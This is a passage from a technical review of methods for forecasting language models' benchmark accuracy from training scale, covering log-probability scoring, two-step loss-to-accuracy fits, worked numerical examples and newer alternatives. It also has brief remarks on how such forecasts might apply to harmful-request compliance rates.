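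Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by noting that the share also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that the next model will double the probability of "in a pouch", from 0.06 to 0.12, and that "in a nest" will stay the same. If "underground" falls to 0.04, the correct answer gets 69% of the total and the model chooses it. If "underground" rises to 0.20, the correct answer gets only 36%, less than before, and the model is still wrong. Predicting the correct answer's probability perfectly is therefore not enough to predict accuracy. A share above 50% guarantees a correct choice, but below that the result can depend on how the rest is divided among the wrong answers.

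Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem. Whether the model gets a question right depends on the strongest wrong answer to that particular question, so the average probability of wrong answers is a poor guide to accuracy. A forecaster would need a separate curve for each wrong answer to each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers usually rise together as compute grows, which gives some reason to think such curves are possible. But models that gave the same probability to a correct answer could differ by many orders of magnitude in the probability they gave to the wrong ones. The researchers did not try to fit such curves or test whether any of their measures could predict the results of a model outside the series.

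Their results also weaken the case for using the Brier score to avoid sudden jumps, because a smoother score does not recover the information lost when the calculation includes the wrong answers.

In safety tests, how much competing answers matter depends on the decoding method. Under sampling at a temperature of 1, a harmful answer with a probability of 0.001 appears about once in a thousand tries, however the model divides the remaining probability among other answers. Under greedy decoding, it appears only if each of its tokens is more probable than every alternative, so its probability could rise for several generations of models without any change in what users see.

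### Which measure gives the better forecast

The raw probability of the correct answer follows compute more closely than accuracy does, but developers want to predict accuracy. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested which measure is more useful for choosing training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, then checked whether results from the small models could predict which of two collections would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model.

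For most small models, the probability of the correct answer worked at least as well as any other measure. On two programming tests, using it raised the share of correct decisions from about chance to 80%. For models closer to the target size, accuracy and the measures that penalise wrong answers tended to predict better. At small sizes, the sum of the probabilities of all the listed answers, right and wrong, was also among the best predictors. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this sum may reflect how much text on the subject a model has seen. A raw score can therefore give a useful forecast without showing that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, which fits the objection Du and colleagues raised.

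Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found a similar shift with size. They compared measures by whether scores rise steadily during training, differ clearly from chance and rank models consistently. In models with 2 billion parameters, the probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons with other measures, and accuracy won 6%. In models with 7 to 9 billion, the shares were 63% and 37%, though only three models of that size were tested. Qian and colleagues also warn that a score can meet all their criteria while measuring only a narrow skill.

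Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show that a steady measure may still be a poor predictor of accuracy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calculated the ratio of how far a test separates models to how much its scores fluctuate. Switching from the usual score to the bits per byte of the correct answer raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. Yet when Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer on the same test to predict the accuracy of their largest models, the predictions remained close to guessing. They were more than 80% correct only when the researchers predicted that probability instead of accuracy. Accuracy may have been too noisy a target, because models of that size solve few such problems.

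### Letters, full answers or both

The way a prompt presents the choices also affects the score. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, who also tracked risky answers across model sizes, compared three formats on the MMLU exam questions. For the kangaroo question they would work like this:

- In the lettered format, the prompt lists the three answers as A, B and C, and the researcher scores only the correct letter.
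- In the continuation format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher scores "in a pouch".
- In the combined format, the prompt lists the lettered answers, and the researcher scores the letter and the text together, as in "B. in a pouch".

They measured R², the share of the variation in the models' loss on the answers that scale could explain, and the highest accuracy in each format.

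| Format | R² | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Continuation | 0.68 | 57.7% |
| Combined | 0.61 | 81.3% |

The lettered format gives high accuracy, but its loss is hard to predict. One likely reason is that small models have not learned to connect letters with answers, so their scores partly measure familiarity with exams. Qian and colleagues also found this format the least informative for their smaller models. In the continuation format, the correct answer has to share its probability with other wordings of the same idea, such as "inside its mother's pouch". Listing the choices shows the model which wording to use, and Held and colleagues say that scoring the full text lets progress appear in smaller models. The combined format keeps most of both advantages, at least on MMLU. Because the format affects the score, two published curves for "the log-probability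 of the correct answer" may not be comparable, even for the same questions and models.

### Who can make these measurements

Anyone who has a model's parameters can score any text with it, but outsiders who use a model through a commercial interface often cannot, because many of these interfaces have offered few or no log-probabilities. Kauf and colleagues noted in 2024 that access was becoming more restricted for newer models. Partial access is often not enough. If an interface returns only the few most probable tokens at each position, a rare harmful answer will usually not be among them. If it returns probabilities only for text the model has just written, a tester cannot supply a fixed answer.

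Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for comparing log-probabilities. Kauf and colleagues tested both methods of judging which sentence was more plausible on three 7-billion-parameter models, before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Log-probabilities picked the more plausible sentence well above chance in all of them, but two of the three models did no better than chance on any version of the direct question. For the third, Mistral, neither method was always better. On pairs like the one about the nanny, instruction tuning lowered its log-probability accuracy from 82% to 73% but raised its accuracy on one direct question from 63% to 84%.

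Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are also hard to score, even for testers with full access. The probability of the final answer is an average over every line of reasoning the model might produce. Scoring the answer straight after the prompt skips the reasoning, and scoring it after one sampled line of reasoning gives only one term of the average. To estimate the full average, the tester has to go back to sampling.

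## Predicting task accuracy from pretraining loss in two steps

Developers often want to know how a large model will score on a test before they pay to train it. They can train much smaller models cheaply, but on a hard test those may all score near chance, which leaves no trend to extend. The usual solution has two steps. The first predicts the large model's loss, which falls smoothly even among small models. The second converts that loss into an accuracy, using a link function fitted to existing models. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from tests of ability, such as exam questions.

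### Step one: from scale to loss

Step one fits a curve to the final losses of the small models. The simplest version uses training compute *C*, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training):

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A*/*C*^α

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because some text is unpredictable. *A* and α determine how far above *E* the loss starts and how quickly it approaches it. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters *N* times the number of training tokens *D*, so a small model trained for a long time can use as much compute as a large one trained briefly and still end with a different loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, therefore keep the two apart:

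*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

This version has five constants to fit, so it needs several model sizes, each trained on several amounts of text. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size, and each finished run supplies one data point.

*L* can be the general pretraining loss, measured on held-out text such as C4, a large collection of web pages. It can also be a task loss, which is the average loss on the test's correct answers, usually measured in bits per byte.

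### Step two: from loss to accuracy

The link function is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(*L*) = *b* + *a*/(1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

At high losses, accuracy is close to *b*, the score from guessing. As the loss falls, accuracy rises towards a ceiling of *a* + *b*. It is halfway between these two values when the loss equals *L*₀, and *k* sets how steep the rise is. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this method assumes both that one average loss contains enough information to predict accuracy and that the relation has this shape.

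Each data point is the loss and accuracy of one model. Partly trained models also provide data points, so Bhagia and colleagues got about 1,400 from their 16 training runs.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained four small models and wants to predict a fifth model's accuracy on a test with four options per question. The fifth model uses 100 times as much compute as the largest of the four.

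| Training compute (FLOPs) | Task loss | Loss above the floor of 0.40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.400 | 1.000 | 25.1% |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.200 | 0.800 | 25.8% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.040 | 0.640 | 28.9% |
| 10²¹ | 0.912 | 0.512 | 37.4% |
| 10²³ (not yet trained) | 0.728 (predicted) | 0.328 (predicted) | 66.7% (predicted) |

The fit in step one gives a floor *E* of 0.40. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above that floor by 0.8. Two more increases reduce it from 0.512 to 0.328, for a total loss of 0.728. In step two, the four pairs of loss and accuracy fit a sigmoid with *b* = 0.25, *a* = 0.75, *k* = 10 and *L*₀ = 0.75. Putting 0.728 into this formula gives a predicted accuracy of 66.7%. Extending the last rise in accuracy, 8.5 points per tenfold increase, without using the loss would give 54%.

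If the true loss is 0.03 higher than predicted, the effect on accuracy depends on where the model falls on the sigmoid.

| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 0.03 higher | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.400 | 25.1% | 25.1% | 0.03 |
| 1.040 | 28.9% | 27.9% | 1.0 |
| 0.728 | 66.7% | 61.1% | 5.6 |
| 0.450 | 96.4% | 95.3% | 1.2 |

The curve is steepest at *L*₀, where its slope is *ak*/4. In this example, an error of 0.01 in the loss there shifts the accuracy by 1.9 points. The curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted have maximum slopes of about 2.3 points per 0.01 of loss for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, and 0.5 points for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, the loss they predicted for a 13-billion-parameter model was off by 18.5%, but the predicted accuracy was off by only 4.7%.

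They also tried a loss that accounts for the wrong answers, which has the opposite problem. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as this loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65. For the same 13-billion-parameter model, a 0.6% error in predicted loss became a 2.9% error in predicted accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, attribute the poor two-step forecasts in their own tests to this compounding of errors.

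The errors of the two steps can also cancel. On Social IQa, a test about social situations, Bhagia and colleagues gave the sigmoid the true loss of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy prediction was off by 4.7%. When they used the predicted loss, which was off by 4.3%, the accuracy prediction was off by only 2.0%. An accurate final forecast is therefore weak evidence that both curves are right.

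### Four forecasts from 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains forecasts of both loss and task performance, but does not link them. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code. It also predicted how well the model would do on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, after finding that the negative of the average log pass rate across problems followed a power law in compute. A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, so the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of samples.

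OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It said the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, joined the two steps. They predicted the general loss on C4 and converted it into an average error rate over 17 tests, using the link

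Err(*L*) = ε − *k*e^(−γ*L*)

Here the error rate stays near ε, which is roughly the level of guessing, while the loss is high. As the loss falls, the error rate drops faster and faster, like the first half of a sigmoid. The exact-match formula that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to explain sudden jumps is a special case where ε and *k* are 1 and γ is the length of the answer.

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the predicted average across tests was off by 0.05% of its true value. When Gadre and colleagues did the same with two other sets of training text, it was off by 0.14% and 2.94%. Single tests were much harder to predict. For the model whose average was off by 0.05%, the predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26%. Errors on different tests partly cancel in an average. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) later found that most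 of the individual tests in this data did not follow a simple curve.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of accuracy on one test, the ARC Challenge science questions. For step one, Meta measured the loss on the correct answers in models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs. For step two, it added its older Llama 2 models and fitted a sigmoid from loss to accuracy. The forecast slightly underestimated the score of the flagship Llama 3 model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

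Bhagia and colleagues then used the same approach to predict the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on eight tests. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models combined. The forecasts for four tests were within about 2 points of the true accuracy, but those for ARC Challenge were more than 10 points too low. A developer can partly anticipate such failures, because the second step tended to be less accurate on tests where the loss of the largest of the small models fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next.

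The table compares how far each forecast extrapolated, measured as the target model's compute divided by that of the largest small model used in the first step. The HumanEval forecast has only one step, so its ratio uses the largest small model from that step.

| Forecast | Distance | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss on code | at least 10,000 times | no figure; "high accuracy" |
| OpenAI, HumanEval | at least 1,000 times | no figure; one group of six shown |
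| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tests | about 280 and 370 times | 0.05% and 3.6% of the error rate |
| Meta, ARC Challenge | about 3,800 times | no figure; slight underestimate |
| Bhagia and colleagues, eight tests | about 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |

The longest-range forecasts came from companies that each reported the result for one test or part of one, without the size of the error. These results show that a long-range forecast can succeed, but give little evidence of how often. Bhagia and colleagues provide better evidence because they report the failures. They also made forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with nearly 600 times the compute of their largest small model. Errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on three of the steadier tests.

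### General loss or task loss

General loss gives every token equal weight, whether or not it is relevant to the test. If one model improves at predicting computer code and another improves by the same amount at predicting science textbooks, their general losses may be equal, but the second will probably do better on science questions. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that open models with the same average loss can differ in accuracy, even when the loss comes from text related to the tests. They improved their predictions by learning a separate weight for each token. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) instead combined the losses on many texts, but needed more than 200 validation sets to predict 14 benchmarks accurately. A task loss is simpler because it counts only the tokens of the correct answers.

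The advantage is smaller when all the models are trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss then have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, training length or architecture. Krajewski and colleagues, who also held the training text fixed, found that several surrogates, including general loss and the log-probability of the answer, tracked accuracy about equally well.

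Bhagia and colleagues got mixed results when they compared task loss with C4 loss. Task loss gave better forecasts on most of the eight tests, and they recommend it as a general rule. But C4 loss had the lower average error, about 2 points for the smaller target model and a little over 3 for the larger, because it did far better on ARC Challenge and ARC Easy. They give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, which have less noise because each has over 10,000 questions. On those two, forecasts from task loss missed by 0.3 to 2.1 points and forecasts from C4 loss by 1.1 to 4.7. They also suspect that C4 contains text similar to some of the tests, which would not help with a task on an unfamiliar subject.

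### Which models each step can use

The two steps differ in whether a developer can use other people's models. The curve in step one describes the loss that a particular training recipe reaches with a given amount of compute. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on the same text sources in different proportions, and at equal compute the two series differed in accuracy on several tests. Another company's model, trained with its own data and settings, is therefore little help in predicting the loss that a developer's next model will reach.

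How a model reached its loss matters much less in step two. Any model can supply a pair of loss and accuracy, provided the developer measures both on the same questions and adjusts for differences between tokenizers. Meta could use its Llama 2 models to fit the sigmoid even though they were trained on a different mixture of text and used a different tokenizer. Held and colleagues fitted a link to their own models and found that it also predicted the MMLU accuracy of three outside families, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, from their losses. Using one link across model families works better with a task loss, because general loss predicts accuracy less reliably across models trained on different text.

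Borrowed models can fill in the upper part of the curve, which small models do not reach. In the worked example, a sigmoid that levels off at 60% instead of 100% matches the accuracies of all four small models to within 0.2 points, but it predicts 54% for the large model instead of 67%. One strong model from another family could show which curve is right. By including the Llama 2 models, Meta reduced the compute gap that the sigmoid had to bridge from a factor of 3,800 to about 50.

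Other researchers dealt with the same problem differently. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%. For the second step, Gadre and colleagues added a model with 1.4 billion parameters that they had not needed for the first, which raised total compute about elevenfold. Without it, the error in their best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

Small models sometimes supply no useful pairs for fitting the sigmoid. Bhagia and colleagues' small models did no better than guessing on the version of MMLU in which the model answers with a letter. The researchers had to fit the sigmoid to early checkpoints of the large models instead, taken up to a quarter or half of the way through training. The forecasts were then accurate to within 0.4 points, but they required much more compute and could only be made once the large models were partly trained.

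### What a safety forecast would need

A developer could try the same procedure to forecast how often a future model will comply with harmful requests. The developer would have to measure the loss on text that represents this behaviour, such as compliant answers to those requests, and do so after post-training, because refusal depends heavily on it. Post-training matters less for exam questions. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after it, on average. The two-step forecasts described here mostly leave post-training out. Gadre and colleagues did not consider it, Krajewski and colleagues say it may require different formulas, and Held and colleagues measured the probability of risky answers only before post-training and left its effects to future work.

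Step one would therefore need models of several sizes that had all gone through the same post-training. If the developer improved the safety data between sizes, the curve would mix the effect of size with the effect of the data. The amount of post-training also matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) treats it as a separate variable in a formula that predicts a model's reward after reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from its size, its pretraining data and the compute used for reinforcement learning. A similar study of refusals with five model sizes and three amounts of safety training would need 15 post-trained models. The loss on compliant answers might also rise with size if larger models learn more from safety training. If the loss rose over one range of sizes and fell over another, the usual formula would not fit.

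Using other models to fit step two would be riskier for safety behaviour than for exams. Suppose safety training cuts the probability of the first token of a 100-token compliant answer from 0.5 to one in a million and changes nothing else. The average loss on that answer rises by only 0.13 per token (in natural logarithms). Another model could have the same average loss because it is slightly worse at predicting every token, yet still comply readily with different wording. A link fitted to one model would give the wrong compliance rate for the other.

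Errors in the loss matter more on the flat part of the sigmoid when the target behaviour is rare. An error of 0.03 hardly changes an accuracy near the level of guessing, but a developer may need to know whether a model complies once in 1,000 requests or once in 10,000. If guessing contributes nothing, the lower end of the sigmoid is close to *a*e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀)). With a *k* of 10, an error of 0.03 changes the compliance rate by a factor of 1.35, and an error of 0.1 by a factor of 2.7, however low the rate is. Such differences would barely affect an ordinary fit to percentages, so the developer would do better to fit the logarithm of the rate, much as OpenAI did with its pass rates.

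That requires small models whose compliance rates are high enough to measure. For ability tests, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a possible workaround, which is to give models hints of varying strength, so that even weak ones solve some problems, and extrapolate from the results. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, this method predicted the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times the compute to within 3 points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. For harmful requests, a comparable hint might be the opening words of a compliant answer, but the resulting rates would measure compliance when an attacker can write the start of the model's response.

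## How often the two-step prediction fails, and the alternatives

The two-step forecasts described above cover at most 17 tests each. A larger collection better shows how often accuracy follows loss closely enough to forecast, and in one such collection it did so less than half the time.

### Eighteen tests out of 46

Gadre and colleagues ran their models on 46 tests, including the 17 in their average. Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against pretraining loss for all 46 and sorted the plots by shape. A test counted as predictable if its results fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential in Gadre and colleagues' link function. Eighteen tests, or 39%, met this standard. The other 28 fell into five groups:

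- **Inverse:** accuracy fell as the loss improved.
- **Nonmonotonic:** accuracy changed direction along the way.
- **Noisy:** accuracy improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** accuracy showed no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** accuracy stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

The 39% figure depends on the standard used. A sigmoid describes the breakthrough tests well, and most two-step forecasts use one, so these tests don't count as failures for every version of the method. They are still hard to forecast if all the small models are on the flat part of the curve. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off between the groups, so another reader of the same plots might count a few more or fewer than 18.

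Some of the scatter may come from small tests. The collection includes two sets of 60 questions from WinoGender, a test of gender bias. A score of 50% on 60 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points, enough to hide most trends. The same score on BBQ, a test of social bias with 58,492 questions, has a standard error of 0.2 points. The collection labels both tests "safety", along with one on recognising personal data. All three are multiple-choice, so even a perfect forecast of their scores would not show how often a model complies with a harmful request.

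### The text used to measure loss, and the test set-up

To compare models trained on different data, developers have to measure every model's loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can decide which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached a given accuracy at a higher loss, so RedPajama seemed better. When they measured loss on a collection of computer code, C4 seemed better, even though the models' accuracies were the same.

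This can happen because changing the text shifts each series of models along the loss axis by a different amount. Suppose two models both score 50%, one trained on web pages and the other on web pages and code. Their losses on web text are equal, but on code the first has a loss of 1.6 and the second 1.1. Plotted against code loss, the first model seems to reach 50% with less skill at prediction, but it is only worse at predicting code. A developer who keeps the training data and the measuring text fixed avoids the problem. It matters more when a developer compares data sets or uses other companies' models to fit the link function.

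The set-up of the test can also change the shape of a trend. Ten tests appear both in Gadre and colleagues' results and in those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had compared 25 collections of training text. To put the two on the same axes, Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 of Magnusson and colleagues' checkpoints. They highlight three tests on which the trends differed:

| Test | Gadre and colleagues' models | Magnusson and colleagues' models |
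|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | nonmonotonic | clean trend |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | visible trend | no trend |
| MMLU | upward | upward, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

The BoolQ result differs because the second set of models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend. The other differences are harder to explain because the two groups used different model designs, prompts, numbers of worked examples and, for CommonsenseQA, numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues excluded Social IQa, one of the ten tests, because its answer key was wrong in an early version of the software that Gadre and colleagues used.

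Evaluation format probably accounts for some of the irregularity. The two testing programs differ in whether the prompt lists the answer choices, and in the comparison described earlier, Held and colleagues found that format strongly affects how well scale explains the loss on MMLU answers. They compared formats on only that test, so their result doesn't show how many of the 28 irregular tests would become regular with a better format.

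Lourie and colleagues note that their data come from only two studies, which may share biases they did not notice. They also limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better measurement methods could make more tests predictable.

### Predicting accuracy straight from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that the intermediate step is part of the problem. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, in 130 experiments, and predicted accuracy directly from training compute *C*:

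−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

*Q* is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, and *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each test. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor. If that factor is 0.6, *Q* might rise with each increase from 4% to 14%, 30%, 49%, 65% and 77%, which gives the S-shape common in test results. The formula holds for models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter.

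They compared this power law with three other methods. One also predicted the final metric directly, but used a more flexible curve, the broken neural scaling law, which has six constants instead of two and allows the trend to change slope. The other two first predicted the loss on the correct answer, then converted it to the final metric with either a straight line or a sigmoid. They fitted all four methods to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and made forecasts for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

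| Method | R² on the fitted models | Typical error on the fitted models | Forecast error | Forecast error as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 0.986 | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 2.0% |
| Direct, broken law | 0.993 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 2.7% |
| Two-step, straight line | 0.943 | 2.3 points | 4.4 points | 6.7% |
| Two-step, sigmoid | 0.974 | 1.7 points | 4.7 points | 6.4% |

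Krajewski and colleagues write that the two-step methods often fitted the existing models better but gave worse forecasts. They give the example of ARC Challenge, where the two-step sigmoid fitted better than the broken law but extrapolated poorly. The averages in the table do not show this pattern for the two-step methods, which were both worse on the fitted models as well. The table shows it most clearly between the two direct methods, where the broken law fitted better than the power law on both measures but gave worse forecasts.

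That gap is also less general than it looks, because the direct methods' averages match the results for only five multiple-choice tests. Across all twelve tests, the average forecast error was 4.7% for the power law and 5.0% for the broken law, and each had the lower error on six.

The advantage over the two-step methods is larger, but the extrapolation was much shorter than in the two-step forecasts described earlier, which covered compute gaps of about 80 to 3,800 times. The direct method also needs small models that already score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the power law only to models at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The direct method therefore cannot be used when every small model is at chance, the situation that led developers to use loss.

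They also extended the formula to predict, from model scale and number of attempts, the share of programming problems a model solves at least once. They fitted it to smaller models with up to 32 attempts per problem. For the remaining combinations of model and number of attempts, its predictions on HumanEval were off by 2.8 points on average.

### How a better fit can give a worse forecast

A flexible curve can fit the measurement errors along with the trend. Suppose accuracy truly rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and each of four measurements is wrong by one point. A developer fits a straight line and a cubic curve, which has enough constants to pass through all four points.

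| Training compute (FLOPs) | True accuracy | Measured | Straight line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 30% | 31% | 30.6% | 31% |
| 10¹⁹ | 40% | 39% | 40.2% | 39% |
| 10²⁰ | 50% | 51% | 49.8% | 51% |
| 10²¹ | 60% | 59% | 59.4% | 59% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 80% | – | 78.6% | 31% |

The cubic misses by 49 points despite an R² of 1, while the line misses by 1.4 with an R² of 0.993. A cubic is an unrealistic choice for forecasting accuracy, but any extra constant carries some of the same risk.

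Simple curves can mislead too, because several may fit almost equally well. In the worked example of the two-step method, the loss fell from 1.400 to 0.912 over four models, towards a floor of 0.40. Curves with a floor of 0 or 0.60 also pass within 0.01 of all four losses. For the model with 100 times more compute, floors of 0, 0.40 and 0.60 give losses of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.77, which the sigmoid converts into accuracies of 75%, 67% and 59%. Errors of 0.01 in the measured losses could make any of the three curves fit best.

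*Small-Scale Experiments* found this problem in real training runs. It fitted the usual loss formula several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimates of the floor varied widely. The paper also compared two ways of arranging a model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. The design that did worse at the sizes tested appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes when each had its own floor, but never when they shared one. The two fits were about equally accurate on the largest models trained, so that check could not show which was right.

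Poor training of the small models can also spoil the first step. Small models are especially sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they could not see a reliable scaling law. The law became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

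### An index built from public models

Researchers can avoid training a series of small models by using models that others have already released. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 of them. The method summarises each model's scores on standard tests as a position on a few capability scales. It assumes that performance on a harder task depends only on that position, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. If one family needs ten times as much compute as another to reach a given position, the two should still perform equally well on the harder task once they reach it.

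Differences between model families provide more data here, although they complicate an ordinary scaling law. Ruan reports that several abilities which had seemed to emerge suddenly followed a smooth sigmoid along these scales and could be predicted from smaller models. Scores on simpler tests also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as agents.

To forecast a model that does not exist yet, a developer must still predict its position on the capability scales from its planned compute, and that prediction can be wrong. The second step assumes that this position predicts the model's behaviour, which is doubtful for refusals. Two companies could release equally capable models, one with extensive safety training and one with none. The models would have nearly the same positions on the scales but very different compliance rates.

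### Letting a network learn the curve

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fitted formula with a small neural network, called NeuNeu, that learns from past training runs how accuracy tends to develop. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far in a run, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Averaging those probabilities into a single loss would discard their distribution. The training data came from 144 public runs, each with results on 66 tests.

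NeuNeu was given the first 20% of each new run and predicted accuracy over the rest. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a sigmoid fitted to the average loss, even though the sigmoid was given the true future losses and so had no error from the first step. NeuNeu also predicted a range for each result. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the true values contained 77.6%, so its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. NeuNeu's advantage over the sigmoid was greatest on unfamiliar model families, where the sigmoid's errors were about four times as large as on runs similar to the training data.

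The separate token probabilities contributed little to this result. A version of the network without any loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the flexible predictor and the record of earlier accuracies. This is discouraging for rare safety failures, because a record of all zeros would give the network almost no information. NeuNeu also needs the first fifth of the run it is predicting, so developers cannot use it to predict results before training begins.

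### Following an expert's solution

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, kept the idea of a surrogate but measured it on written solutions to hard problems, most of them from stronger models. They ran each candidate model over these solutions by teacher forcing. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the steps before it.

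They recorded ten quantities at each token, including the log-probability of the expert's token, whether that token was among the model's top five choices, and the model's uncertainty. They averaged each quantity in eight ways, some of which gave more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model was unsure. This produced 80 possible surrogates from a single forward pass per solution.

The first task was to rank 18 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six tests of difficult reasoning. Patel and colleagues chose the surrogates using four of the tests and checked the ranking on the other two. A weighted combination of all 80 surrogates had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order. The best single surrogate reached 0.54, and the loss on ordinary web text reached 0.36.

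The second task was to predict the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on ten easier tests after 1.4 million training steps, using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps. The forecast therefore covered a roughly 18-fold increase in training steps. The average errors were 2.4 points with the new surrogates, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. On HellaSwag, all three curves had an R² above 0.9 on the early checkpoints, but their errors at the end were 0.3 points with the surrogates, 9.4 with loss and 10.5 with compute.

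The new surrogates gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. Their average error was lower because they avoided very large misses. Their worst was 6.9 points, compared with about 13 for each of the others. Each test supplied only one final score, so a near-perfect forecast on any one test may be luck. Patel and colleagues found no single surrogate that worked best everywhere. They leave open whether the method can forecast from small models to large ones, since this experiment followed a single model through training.

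An expert's solution to a dangerous task could show whether a model is close to being able to carry out the task, but it would be less useful for judging whether the model would agree to do so.

### Testing a forecast on a larger model

The alternatives reduced forecast errors in their own tests, but the tests differ in what they held out. *Hinted Scaling Laws*, which measures small models with hints of varying strength, belongs in the same comparison.

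| Method | Held-out results | Error | Error of the usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct power law | larger models, up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 points | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | largest model in each family | 4.3 points (median) | 21 points (median) |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | last 80% of each run | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Patel and colleagues | end of one run, 18 times further on | 2.4 points | 5.9 points |

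The errors are not comparable between rows because the tests and distances differ. Only the first two rows forecast larger models entirely from smaller ones. NeuNeu was trained on models with at most 1 billion parameters and also made predictions for models with up to 12 billion, but it was given the first 20% of each new run, which makes its task different from predicting a larger model's results from smaller models alone.

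A developer can run such a test before relying on a forecast by setting aside the largest model already trained, fitting the curve to the others and predicting its result. In the example with three possible floors, a model with ten times the compute of the fourth would have a loss of 0.79, 0.81 or 0.83. If measurements are accurate to 0.01, that model would give good evidence about which floor is right, although the first four could not. The developer needs to choose the surrogate and the curve before looking at the held-out result, because someone who tries 80 surrogates will probably find one that matches it by chance. Patel and colleagues dealt with this by choosing each surrogate before making the long forecast. They fitted all the candidates to the first half of the early checkpoints and kept the one that best predicted the second half.

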